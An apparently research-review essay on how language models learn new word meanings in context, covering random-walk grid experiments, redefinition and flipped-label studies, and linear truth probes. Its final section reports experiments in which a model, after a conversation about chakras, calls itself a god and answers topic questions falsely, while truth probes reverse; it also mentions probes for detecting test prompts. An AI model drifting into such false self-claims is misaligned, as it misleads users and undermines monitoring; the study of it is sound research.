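A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the hidden state of the current one. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour. Over many occurrences of "apple", each of its neighbours comes before it about equally often, so its average hidden state will contain "apple" plus a bit of every neighbour. Arditi models this with a single step:

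$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} e_j$$

The effect is easiest to see with three words in a line, A–B–C, where A and C each have B as their only neighbour. Let each word start with a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and is otherwise 0:

| Word | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ |
| B | $(0, 1, 0)$ | $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$ |
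| C | $(0, 0, 1)$ | $(0, 1, 1)$ |

Before mixing, every pair of words is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, apart, so the three points form an equilateral triangle, which doesn't show which words are neighbours. After mixing, A and B are $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or 0.71, apart, and so are B and C. A and C are still 1.41 apart, so B is halfway between them. The three points therefore lie on a straight line in the right order, and PCA would display them that way.

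The Dirichlet energy also falls, from 8 to 2 when each pair is counted in both directions, as in the formula. Some of the drop is because the points are closer together overall, but the energy still halves relative to their total spread. One round of adding in the previous word is therefore enough to lower the energy, without any search for the graph's structure.

Keeping each word's own vector in the sum matters because B follows both A and C. If the hidden states represented only the next word, A and C would be in the same place and B somewhere else. Neighbours on the grid also never share a possible next word, so the picture at layer 26 can't come purely from the model's predictions, even though a token's hidden state in the higher layers often strongly reflects what comes next.

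Arditi applied the mixing step to sixteen random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. PCA showed a shapeless cloud before mixing and a clear 4×4 grid afterwards. The reply also plots individual hidden states from Llama instead of averages. Occurrences of "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", and those after "egg" tended to lie between the averages for "egg" and "math". We would expect this if each hidden state contains some of the previous word.

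In Llama, the first two principal components of the hidden states closely matched the spectral embedding of the graph, a standard way of drawing a network on a page, with cosine similarities of about 0.95 for the grid. This match is to be expected on either account. Park and colleagues prove that if a set of vectors minimises the Dirichlet energy without collapsing, its first two principal components must match the spectral embedding, and they suggest that the model is carrying out something like energy minimisation internally. Neighbour mixing would also produce a close match, because it weakens patterns in which neighbours differ and preserves those that change smoothly from one word to the next, which are the ones that spectral embeddings use.

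The weekday result probably doesn't separate them either. If each day starts with a strong position in the ordinary week and its new neighbours add a smaller contribution, the old circle could easily still occupy the first two components. But Arditi tested only the 4×4 grid, so nobody has checked this.

### What the copying account leaves open

The toy model adds the previous word's vector unchanged, whereas a real attention head first passes it through matrices that discard most of its dimensions. It also has one step in place of 32 layers. A larger problem, which Arditi acknowledges, is that the grid appears only after many tokens. Previous-token heads work from the second token of the walk onwards, so the grid should appear early if mixing is the whole explanation.

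Something about the individual hidden states must be changing as the context grows. Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 tokens of sixteen walks, so once a walk is longer than that, more context doesn't add data to the average, yet the grid still gets clearer. Noise in the averages therefore can't fully explain the delay, even though early on a word has occurred only a few times, and after only some of its neighbours.

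Accuracy also rises late. After 1,000 tokens, each ordered pair of neighbours has appeared about twenty times, which seems like more than a copying rule should need. Arditi doesn't explain the delay. The model may start out predicting ordinary text, so that a list of unrelated nouns has to go on for some time before the evidence for copying outweighs that tendency.

Park and colleagues offer a different idea, based on percolation. If someone adds links to a network one at a time at random, most of the nodes suddenly join up at a certain point. They suggest that the model's accuracy rises sharply when the links it has learned reach that point. They call the analogy loose. It also fits the ring better than the grid, because the grid's links come from a single walk and are connected from the start. It could still apply to the grid if the model needs to see a pair several times before it registers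 the link.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, extend neighbour mixing to many layers, and Arditi points to their theory as a possibly more complete account. (Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original experiment.) In their model, the hidden states of a word at position $k$ lie within $\gamma/\sqrt{k}$ of a common vector $z_x$, where $\gamma$ is a constant, so different occurrences of the word become more alike as the text goes on. Each layer then replaces a word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors for a related set of words $f(x)$, such as its neighbours:

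$$z'_x = \frac{\sum_{y \in f(x)} \pi_y z_y}{\sum_{y \in f(x)} \pi_y}$$

The weight $\pi_y$ is the fraction of the walk spent on word $y$. As successive layers repeat this step, differences between neighbouring words shrink and the broad layout of the graph remains.

This gives a reason for the grid to sharpen with context, but $1/\sqrt{k}$ shrinks steadily, which on its own suggests gradual rather than sudden improvement. The theory also assumes the attention pattern instead of deriving it from the hidden states, and its main version leaves out the residual connections that carry a word's own vector from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues report that their assumptions about attention account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

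### Tests since the reply

Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* tried removing the grid directly from the hidden states. Ten runs with the same words in the same places gave ten pairs of principal components, and three directions captured 93.3% of the variation among them. Removing those three directions reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

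Ransome also switched off heads that the post calls copy heads, which from the description and the scores appear to be the previous-token heads. (Its summary of Arditi's reply says that removing induction heads destroyed the grid, but it was removing previous-token heads that did so.) The table puts these results beside Arditi's:

| Removed from the model | Grid in the PCA picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
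| Nothing | Clear | about 90% |
| Top 32 induction heads (Arditi) | Still there | about 40% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads (Arditi) | Broken up | about 30% |
| Three grid directions (Ransome) | Removed directly | 69.5% |
| Top 32 copy heads (Ransome) | Not reported | 28% |
| Both of the last two | Removed directly | 20% |

Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help the model, rather than a by-product. The result does show that the model uses those three directions. But the sixteen words also differ most along them, so removing them makes "apple" harder to tell from "plane". That would also impair an induction circuit, which depends on identifying the current word and the one before it. Removing three random directions is not a very informative control, because in 4,096 dimensions they contain on average less than 0.1% of a vector's squared length. A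 fairer control would remove three directions that have as much variance as the grid ones but don't reflect the layout.

Another of Ransome's findings supports neighbour mixing. The grid occupied almost the same directions each time the same words had the same places, but the directions were barely related when those words were rearranged. This is what we should see if a word's position comes from the vectors of its neighbours, since rearranging the words changes their neighbours. If the model instead slotted words into a general-purpose map, we might expect it to use the same directions for any layout.

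The strongest evidence against pure copying comes from *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, they tested Gemma-2-27B on short walks through a 6×6 grid after about 1,000 tokens of context. Including the exact test walk once near the beginning of the context barely changed the results, which they take as a sign that the model doesn't rely solely on copying. But an induction circuit of the kind Arditi describes copies pairs. The grid has 120 ordered pairs of neighbours, so the model had already seen each one about eight times, and one more occurrence would hardly matter.

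The second experiment by Hosseini and colleagues is harder to explain by copying. The walk took place on a hidden 4×4 grid, and each position had four words of similar meaning, such as four animals or four foods. At each step, one of the four, chosen at random, appeared in the context. They kept certain pairs of words from adjacent positions out of the context. When tested on those pairs, the model still gave higher scores to the legal next words than to others, though the gap was smaller than for pairs that had appeared in the context.

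A rule that only repeats exact pairs couldn't do this, but a looser one might. Olsson and colleagues proposed that in large models the same heads also complete patterns approximately, predicting something like B after something like A. Since the four words at each position had similar meanings, seeing one animal followed by one food could raise the score of another food after another animal. Ruling this out would require groups of words with unrelated meanings. Hosseini and colleagues also didn't alter any heads or hidden states, so they can't tell which mechanism was responsible.

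The most recent grid test is in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026), which compares ordinary models with two kinds that reuse their layers. Depth-grown models start shallow and gain layers by duplication during training, while looped models run the same block of layers more than once. Each model, with up to 3 billion parameters, was tested on 3×3 and 4×4 grids of common nouns in 200 trials, with new words in new places each time. The paper measures the probability each model assigned to valid neighbours but not the hidden states, so the test doesn't help settle where the grid in the PCA picture comes from.

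Kapl and colleagues plot memorisation curves similar to those Park and colleagues used, but describe them as showing when copying becomes possible, not how well a model can do. On that reading, a model that falls below the curve could still be copying, but imperfectly or not right away. This removes the original experiment's main argument against copying.

Copying seems the more likely explanation for most of the accuracy, and neighbour mixing is the best available explanation of why the picture looks like a grid. Neither explains the delay. The later layers may also make some use of the layout itself. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirms that the structure forms but finds that models have trouble using it.

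### From random walks to real prose

These experiments show that repeated use in a new role can move a word's average hidden state a long way without further training. It is less certain that the finance memo does the same to "kettle", because the memo differs from a random walk in ways that are relevant to the mechanism.

In a walk, the word before "apple" is always one of the words that define its new role, but in the memo the word before "kettle" is usually "a", "the" or "each", as it is in a recipe. Mixing in the previous word adds much the same thing in the memo as in a recipe, so it does almost nothing to bring "kettle" closer to "contract". The hidden state of "kettle" could still change through mechanisms other than the one that produced the grid. Other heads can attend directly to "contract" or "renews", however far back they are, and by the middle layers the hidden state of "each"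 may itself carry information from earlier in the memo.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* points out that many different words can follow "the", or the "New" in "New York", within a single text. Copying what came after the last "the" would therefore be a poor way to predict the next word. A model needs to use more of the context to decide which earlier occurrence is relevant.

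The memo also has much less repetition. In a walk of 1,400 tokens, each of the sixteen words occurs about 87 times on average, and no other words occur. "Kettle" occurs thirty times in the memo's 500 tokens, so 94% of the memo consists of other words, nearly all used normally. This could weaken the effect, but it could also make the new role easier to pick up, because a sentence such as "the customer pays for the kettle in advance" is far more informative than one step of a random walk.

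Induction heads matter in ordinary text. Kapl and colleagues first set aside the strongest function-vector heads, which carry information about the task a prompt demonstrates. They then replaced the outputs of the 9% of heads with the highest induction scores with their average values while the models read 10,000 long web documents. The models became worse at predicting the next token, and the damage grew as the documents went on. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, however, replacing function-vector heads did more damage throughout. So copying is part of how models use a long text, but probably not the largest part in every model.

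Hosseini and colleagues also studied ordinary prose. They treated the hidden states of successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply the path turned at each one. In the middle layers, the path was much straighter for real passages than for the same words in shuffled order. On the grid, it became straighter as the context grew and the predictions improved. This suggests that prose and random walks have something in common. But the measure describes the path from one word to the next and doesn't track any particular word, so we can't use it to find out whether "kettle" has moved towards "contract".

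To find that out, a researcher comparing memos with recipes would also have to control for neighbour mixing by comparing only uses of "kettle" that follow the same word, such as "each kettle" in a memo and "each kettle" in a recipe. If the difference between memos and recipes then disappeared, it would have come from the previous word and not from the new sense. The weekday result is also a reason to look beyond the first two components, since most of the variation in the hidden states of "kettle" might still relate to kitchens even if the model had begun to predict the memo correctly.

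## Whether models act on the new sense

A model's hidden states can contain information that has no effect on its answers. Suppose the hidden state for the thirtieth "kettle" in the finance memo has moved towards the one for "contract". A small classifier trained on the hidden states might detect the new sense even if the model still answered questions as if the memo were about boiling water. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, by Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, calls a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if a researcher can decode it but the model doesn't use it.

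### Encoding a pattern without using it

Lepori and colleagues tested this with the method of Park and colleagues, in which unrelated words stand for places in a hidden layout. The layouts were 4×4 or 5×5 grids of words and lines of 16 or 25 words. The open models were OLMo-2-13B and three versions of Gemma-3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the context length at which distances between hidden states best matched distances in the layout, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to a missing representation.

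The first task was to predict a word that could legally come next. In one version, the sequence was in the model's unfinished reply, and the next word came straight after it. In the other, the sequence was in the user's message, so the model had to begin a reply and write an answer marker before giving the word. The models did well in the first version but struggled in the second, even with longer sequences. Their hidden states reflected the layout about equally well in both.

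The difference would make sense if the model were copying through induction circuits, which look up what followed the current word earlier in the text. The current word is the right one to look up at the end of an unfinished walk, but not after an answer marker. If so, the layout may not have contributed much to the good predictions in the first version either.

A model can't solve the second task, adaptive world modelling, by copying alone. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule that links one position to another, such as "two steps down", but it never states the rule or shows the grid. Suppose a column of the grid contains "apple", "milk", "sun" and "rock", from top to bottom. Under this rule, one example might pair "apple" with "sun", and the model should then pair "milk" with "rock".

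The open models got about 40% right on the 4×4 grid for both the one-step and two-step rules. This is poor for the one-step rule, since picking a random neighbour from the walk would be right 33% of the time, but more impressive for the two-step rule, because the two words never appear next to each other in the walk. When the researchers listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The hidden states also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk, which suggests the model had not carried the layout over to the new task.

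Lepori and colleagues also tested four closed models that write out their reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. These did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were close to perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. Restricting their reasoning often hurt Pro but sometimes helped Flash a great deal, so longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

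A model can also encode two competing interpretations at once. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers gave models four arithmetic examples with an unknown operator. Three examples fitted one rule, such as addition, and the fourth fitted another, such as multiplication. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states detected both rules. Finding the finance sense in the hidden states of "kettle" would therefore not show that the kitchen sense had gone, or which sense would determine the answer.

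### Following a definition

A definition is much easier to use than a hidden grid because it states the new meaning outright. Even so, older models had trouble when the word was already familiar. *WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tested this with sentences in which one key word determines what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The researchers replaced the key word with an invented one, such as "plested", and supplied a dictionary definition. In another version, they attached the definition to an existing word with a different meaning.

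To get an answer, they put each candidate, $o_1$ or $o_2$, in place of the pronoun and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the rest of the text, $y$:

$$\ln P(y \mid x, o_1) - \ln P(y \mid x, o_2)$$

Here $x$ is the text before the pronoun, and a positive difference means the model chooses $o_1$. The definition worked best when it came after the sentence, as part of $y$. The table gives results for PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model, on two sets of sentences. Guessing would score 50%.

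| Key word | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Original word | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Invented word with a definition | 78.6% | 68.5% |
| Known word with a new definition | 75.6% | 60.4% |
| Known word without the definition | 51.1% | 49.7% |

Known words were also harder than invented ones when the definition came first, by 6 points on one set and 2 on the other. The smallest of these differences could easily be noise, but all four are in the same direction. Eisenschlos and colleagues suggest that the familiar form of the word distracts the model.

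The strongest current models have little trouble with simple cases. Wu and Xiao's *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a familiar word or symbol a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two OpenAI models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinition clearly caused the change.

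Translation gives a more mixed picture. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave new English meanings to 150 familiar Mandarin nouns. For example, the prompt might state that the word for "programmer" means "apple" and then ask for a translation of a sentence about one being ripe, or about one having a job. Across nine models, including GPT-5.5, 75% of the translations used the supplied meaning and 19% the familiar one. (The rest used both or neither.)

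Models used the supplied meaning 86% of the time when the surrounding sentence supported it and 64% when the sentence supported the familiar one. The word's frequency mattered less, with rates of 71% for the most common third of the nouns and 79% for the least common third. Changing "means" to "may mean" in the definition lowered the overall rate to 57%, and the rate in sentences that supported the familiar meaning to 39%. The effect of repeating the definition, up to five times, depended on where the copies were in the prompt.

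The models differed widely, from 25% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98% for Gemma-3-27B. A high rate isn't always good, because seven of the nine models used the supplied meaning more than half the time even when the prompt told them to ignore it. A model can also succeed at this task by copying "apple" from the definition into its translation, without working out what follows from the new meaning, as it would have to do to answer a question such as who is owed money when a kettle lapses.

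Most of the memo's sentences would support its definition of "kettle", since customers don't usually renew kitchen appliances. The translation results suggest that such supporting context helps, and that a firm first line ("a kettle is a prepaid contract") would work better than a tentative one.

### How one later sentence changes the effect

A definition's effect also depends on what comes after it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers chose 30 common words (ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives) and used all 870 ordered pairs. For each pair, they instructed the model to interpret the first word as if it were the second. They then had the model complete a sentence and recorded the probability of each of the two words.

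They illustrate the design with "mouse" and "letter"; the real words included "river", "build" and "cold". The test sentence is "The cat chased the tiny gray", which "mouse" would normally complete. The model is first told that "letter" means "mouse". Averaged over all the real pairs, this kind of instruction was enough on its own to raise the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lower that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

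In a second set of prompts, they inserted a sentence before the test, without telling the model what it was for. It was either ordinary ("The mouse eats crumbs") or odd ("The letter eats crumbs"). They measured its effect on the probability of a word $t$ by comparing prompts with and without the sentence:

$$\Delta P(t) = P_{\text{sentence}}(t) - P_{\text{no sentence}}(t)$$

Without an instruction, the single odd use of "letter" for a mouse did almost nothing to make the model use the word that way. The probability of "letter" hardly changed, while that of "mouse" rose by about 5 points.

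After an instruction, the same sentences could matter a great deal:

| Instruction | Next sentence | Relation | Effect on the model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Reinforcing | Still "letter", about as strongly |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Contradicting | Switches from "mouse" to "letter" |
| "Letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Competing | Switches from "letter" to "mouse" |
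| "Mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Compatible | Still "mouse", but less strongly |

In the reinforcing case, the sentence uses "letter" for something that eats crumbs, which agrees with the instruction and adds nothing new. In the contradicting case, the instruction defines "mouse" as "letter", but the sentence uses "letter" as if it meant "mouse", and the model follows the sentence. The conflict is less direct in the competing case, where the instruction makes "letter" the word for a mouse and an ordinary sentence then calls a mouse a "mouse". In the compatible case, the sentence shows only that "mouse" still has its usual meaning, which doesn't rule out a second one. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that this weakens the link between "mouse" and letters.

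A simpler explanation may be that the instruction makes both words relevant, and the more recent one then has an advantage. In all four cases, the model ends up preferring whichever word the inserted sentence contained. Goworek and Dubossarsky mention a similar possibility, contextual entrainment, in which a word becomes more probable because it has already appeared in the prompt. They acknowledge that their experiment can't rule it out. But entrainment wouldn't explain the compatible case, where a further "mouse" made "mouse" less likely.

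However, the weakening in that case may not be robust. When the researchers tested 56 of the pairs with reworded instructions, the two reversals remained, but the smaller effects depended on the wording. The weakening disappeared when the instruction applied to "the rest of this conversation". When the instruction applied to "the next sentence only", the weakening appeared in the reinforcing case too, perhaps because the instruction covered only the inserted sentence.

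The study tested one model, which is small by 2026 standards, with one inserted sentence at a time and no opportunity to reason before answering. More importantly for the kettle question, the instruction concerned how to interpret a word, but the test measured which word the model wrote. A model could interpret "kettle" correctly in the memo and still write "contract" in its summary.

If the results carry over, most of the memo's sentences would count as reinforcing. After a definition of "kettle" as a prepaid contract, "Each kettle lapses at the end of the quarter" plays the same role as "The letter eats crumbs" after "letter" has come to mean "mouse". A reminder to descale the office kettle would be a compatible sentence. If the writer sometimes wrote "each contract lapses" instead, that would be a competing sentence, and it might make the model less likely to use "kettle" itself, which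 would be better for most readers of a summary.

### Learning a sense from examples

In the version of the memo without a definition, the model has to infer the new sense from use. Flipped-label experiments test a harder form of this, in which examples in the prompt swap the meanings of two familiar words. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models, for example, favourable film reviews labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones labelled "positive", then had them label new reviews. The researchers scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that had fully adopted the reversed meanings would get 0%.

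With 16 examples per class, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. There were only two possible labels, so it followed the examples 77.5% of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override a word's usual meaning. They also found that instruction tuning made models less likely to follow flipped labels.

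Later work supported parts of this. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) showed the same effect of size in other model families. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), large open models beat chance on flipped labels, but adding more examples eventually stopped helping. The models' predictions also remained less certain than with normal labels, as if the old meaning still had some influence. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary labels restored much of the ability that instruction tuning had taken away.

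Recent results for small models conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot follow examples whose labels are flipped. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But an answer counts towards this rate only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so even a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero.

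His other figures are more useful. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the true labels on 90.4% of one set of film-review sentences. After eight examples with flipped labels, 52.6% of its answers followed the flipped labels. The examples clearly weakened the usual meanings, but only brought the model to about chance. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, every model learned flipped tasks from the prompt, including two with little more than a billion parameters. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, and eight examples may be too few.

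Flipped labels are probably harder for a model than the new sense of "kettle". Each label takes on the meaning of its opposite, which is the only other label in the prompt, and nothing else in the examples would explain the reversal. In the memo, no other word has to change its meaning, and the sentences contain many clues. A single mention of a customer paying for a kettle in advance and the supplier drawing on it for ninety days gives the model more evidence of the new meaning than one flipped label does.

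### When repetition contradicts an instruction

Repeated use can also work against a stated rule. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested this on 13 models. In one version, the instruction was to answer "USA" to every question, but the researchers then added 1 to 50 replies in which the model appeared to have answered "EU", and the model had to answer one more question. In other versions, the instruction was to translate into Russian but the earlier replies were in French, or to write in a casual style but the earlier replies were formal.

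For fixed phrases such as "USA", only six of the 13 models still followed the instruction more than half the time after three contradictory replies. The table shows results for four of the models, averaged over every number of replies tested.

| Model | Followed the instruction, fixed phrases | Followed the instruction, varied replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
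| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

Scores on a hard science test did not reliably predict which models would resist. The content of the instruction mattered for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when they agreed with the facts or with its training to be helpful, and 6% of the time when they didn't. Reasoning helped both models Camassa and Shiller tried it on. In a separate comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's average from 17% to 64% for fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% for varied replies. Hermes-4 70B sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

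Two further tests on three models examined why varied replies were easier to resist. In one, the model had to label each question as science or humanities, which requires reading the question but produces very uniform replies. The results were like those for fixed phrases. In the other, the replies were short factual statements on a fixed topic unrelated to the questions, and the models resisted at least as well as in the other tests with varied replies. Variety therefore seems to matter more than engagement with the question. This fits an explanation based on copying, because an induction circuit can continue a fixed phrase more easily than one that keeps changing.

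The finance memo falls in between, because the token for "kettle" is the same every time but the sentences around it vary. The repetition also comes from the user, whereas Camassa and Shiller put it in the model's own replies, which may influence the model more. In a well-written memo, the definition and the thirty uses agree. They would conflict if someone changed the definition, for example to make "kettle" mean a discount, and left the rest of the memo unchanged. The experiment suggests that thirty old uses could then outweigh one new line in some models, but we can't tell from it whether they would in prose.

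Wu, Court and Elsner repeated a definition, Wei and colleagues gave many examples of a reversed label, and Camassa and Shiller repeated replies that broke a rule. None of these experiments varied how often a redefined word occurs in ordinary prose, so there is no good estimate of how much more effect thirty uses of the word have than three.

### The memo without its first line

The closest match to the memo comes from Wu and Xiao's main experiment, which tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without the definition of a specialised term. In one contract, "Trademarks" means only the names in an appendix. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, and nothing in that clause indicates that the word has a narrow meaning. When asked whether the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that isn't in the appendix, GPT-5.6-terra answered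 correctly only when it had the definition.

For a more controlled test, they made up a vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some of the terms were common words with new meanings, some were invented words, and some had their usual meaning. The table gives the share of questions that two models got wrong without definitions.

| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
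| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

GPT-6-astra almost always followed a redefinition when it was stated, but got more than a third of the redefined words wrong when the definition was absent. Invented words caused far fewer errors, even though they are rarer. This fits the contrast between "fnurzle" and "kettle", since only the familiar word has an established meaning for a model to fall back on.

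When the researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Flash each question another ten times, it repeated 41% of its original errors identically in all ten answers. Taking the most common of the ten answers still left 65% of the errors on redefined words. For those words, neither disagreement among the answers nor the model's stated confidence did much to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Supplying the original definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the made-up vocabulary from 70% to 97%. Asking the model to explain the term first, without giving it the definition, raised accuracy only to 71%, because the explanations caused nearly as many errors as they fixed.

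In real contracts, the definition corrected only about half of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which a model had drafted. When two other models checked 20 of the contract answers, both agreed with only 13, compared with 18 of 20 for the made-up vocabulary. A definition can also leave out what the question needs. If the memo's first line described a kettle as a prepaid contract but didn't state what happens to the unused balance, a reader couldn't tell from it who is owed money when a kettle lapses early.

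Given the definition, a strong current model would probably answer most questions about the memo correctly, provided the memo contained the answer. Without the definition, the error rates above are probably too pessimistic for someone who pastes in the whole memo, because Wu and Xiao asked about one use of a term at a time. The memo has thirty uses, and many of them make no sense if the term means a kitchen appliance. I expect errors of the "Trademarks" type to be more common than confusion about tea.

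For example, a model might mistake a "kettle" for a subscription or a voucher, which is the right kind of thing but has different rules.

The greater risk is that the model never receives most of the memo. Company search tools often pass a model only the few passages that best match a question. When Wu and Xiao tested retrieval on contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. Even if a memo's first line is clear, the model may therefore receive only one or two of the thirty uses, without that line. If it receives only "Replace any kettle that is more than ninety days old", both senses fit, and it would have little reason to choose the financial one.

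## How representations change over a long conversation

Repeated use can change a word's hidden states, and a conversation can similarly change how a model represents a concept, such as whether an answer is true. To measure this, researchers look for a linear direction, which is a line in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. Several experiments suggest that this direction often doesn't keep the same meaning from one text to another, so a researcher who fits it on a few hundred short sentences may get wrong results when using it in a long conversation.

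### Finding a direction from labelled examples

The researcher starts with sentences labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The model processes each one, and the researcher keeps a hidden state from one layer, often at the last token, because attention can bring information there from the whole sentence. The simplest method, one of several that Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, compare, subtracts the average for the false sentences from the average for the true ones:

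$$\theta = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

The score of a new sentence is the dot product $\theta \cdot h$, and the sentence is classified as true if its score is above some threshold. This kind of small classifier is called a linear probe. Suppose the averages are $(4, 2)$ for true sentences and $(0, 2)$ for false ones. The direction $\theta$ is then $(4, 0)$, the two averages score 16 and 0, and a natural threshold is the midpoint, 8.

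Many researchers use logistic regression instead, which adjusts a vector $w$ until it gives the correct labels high probability. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probability is

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\left(w \cdot (h - \mu)\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state in the training examples and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

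Neither method guarantees that the direction represents truth. Poulis and Terzi's team trained probes on simple statements about cities, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 were wrong almost every time. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way. Probes trained on the same examples in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

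A direction also depends on the wording of the examples used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for whether a prompt announces that the model is being tested. He wrote six announcements and six descriptions of ordinary use, and put the same tasks inside each. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but the similarity fell to 0.37 when the pairs of wordings differed. Random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0, so the wordings had something in common, but each direction still depended heavily on its own phrasing.

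### Answers that change sides

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction for factual answers stays reliable as a conversation goes on. They gave their main model, Gemma 3 27B, yes/no questions followed by "Yes" or "No", as if it had already answered, and recorded its hidden state at the answer. This let them score both answers, including the one the model wouldn't have given.

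If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ the factual answer and $a^-$ the other, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

A positive margin means that the factual answers score higher overall. A negative one means that the two have changed places.

They began with a prompt announcing "opposite day", on which the model should reverse its answers. The prompt included two reversed answers, including one that the Earth is larger than the sun. By the end of these three exchanges, the margin on unrelated science questions was negative. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and Qwen3 14B showed similar changes.

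The probe may have found the direction for "the answer I should give here" rather than for factual answers, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training set, keeping the factual labels. The new direction had to separate factual from non-factual answers whether or not the model was reversing them.

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both cases, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

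| Questions | Right with no context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The model got every question on the topic wrong in the chakras conversation. Guessing would score 50%, so confusion alone doesn't explain the result. The identity questions, such as whether it is a large language model, were supposed to be generic, but a conversation in which the model calls itself a god is relevant to them. The consciousness questions are less clear-cut, because the answer key assumes the model has no subjective experience, which some people would dispute.

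### How much the role matters

The results were similar when the model wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation instead of replaying someone else's script. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. But the margin barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and a story about a conscious language model changed it less than the conversation about consciousness had.

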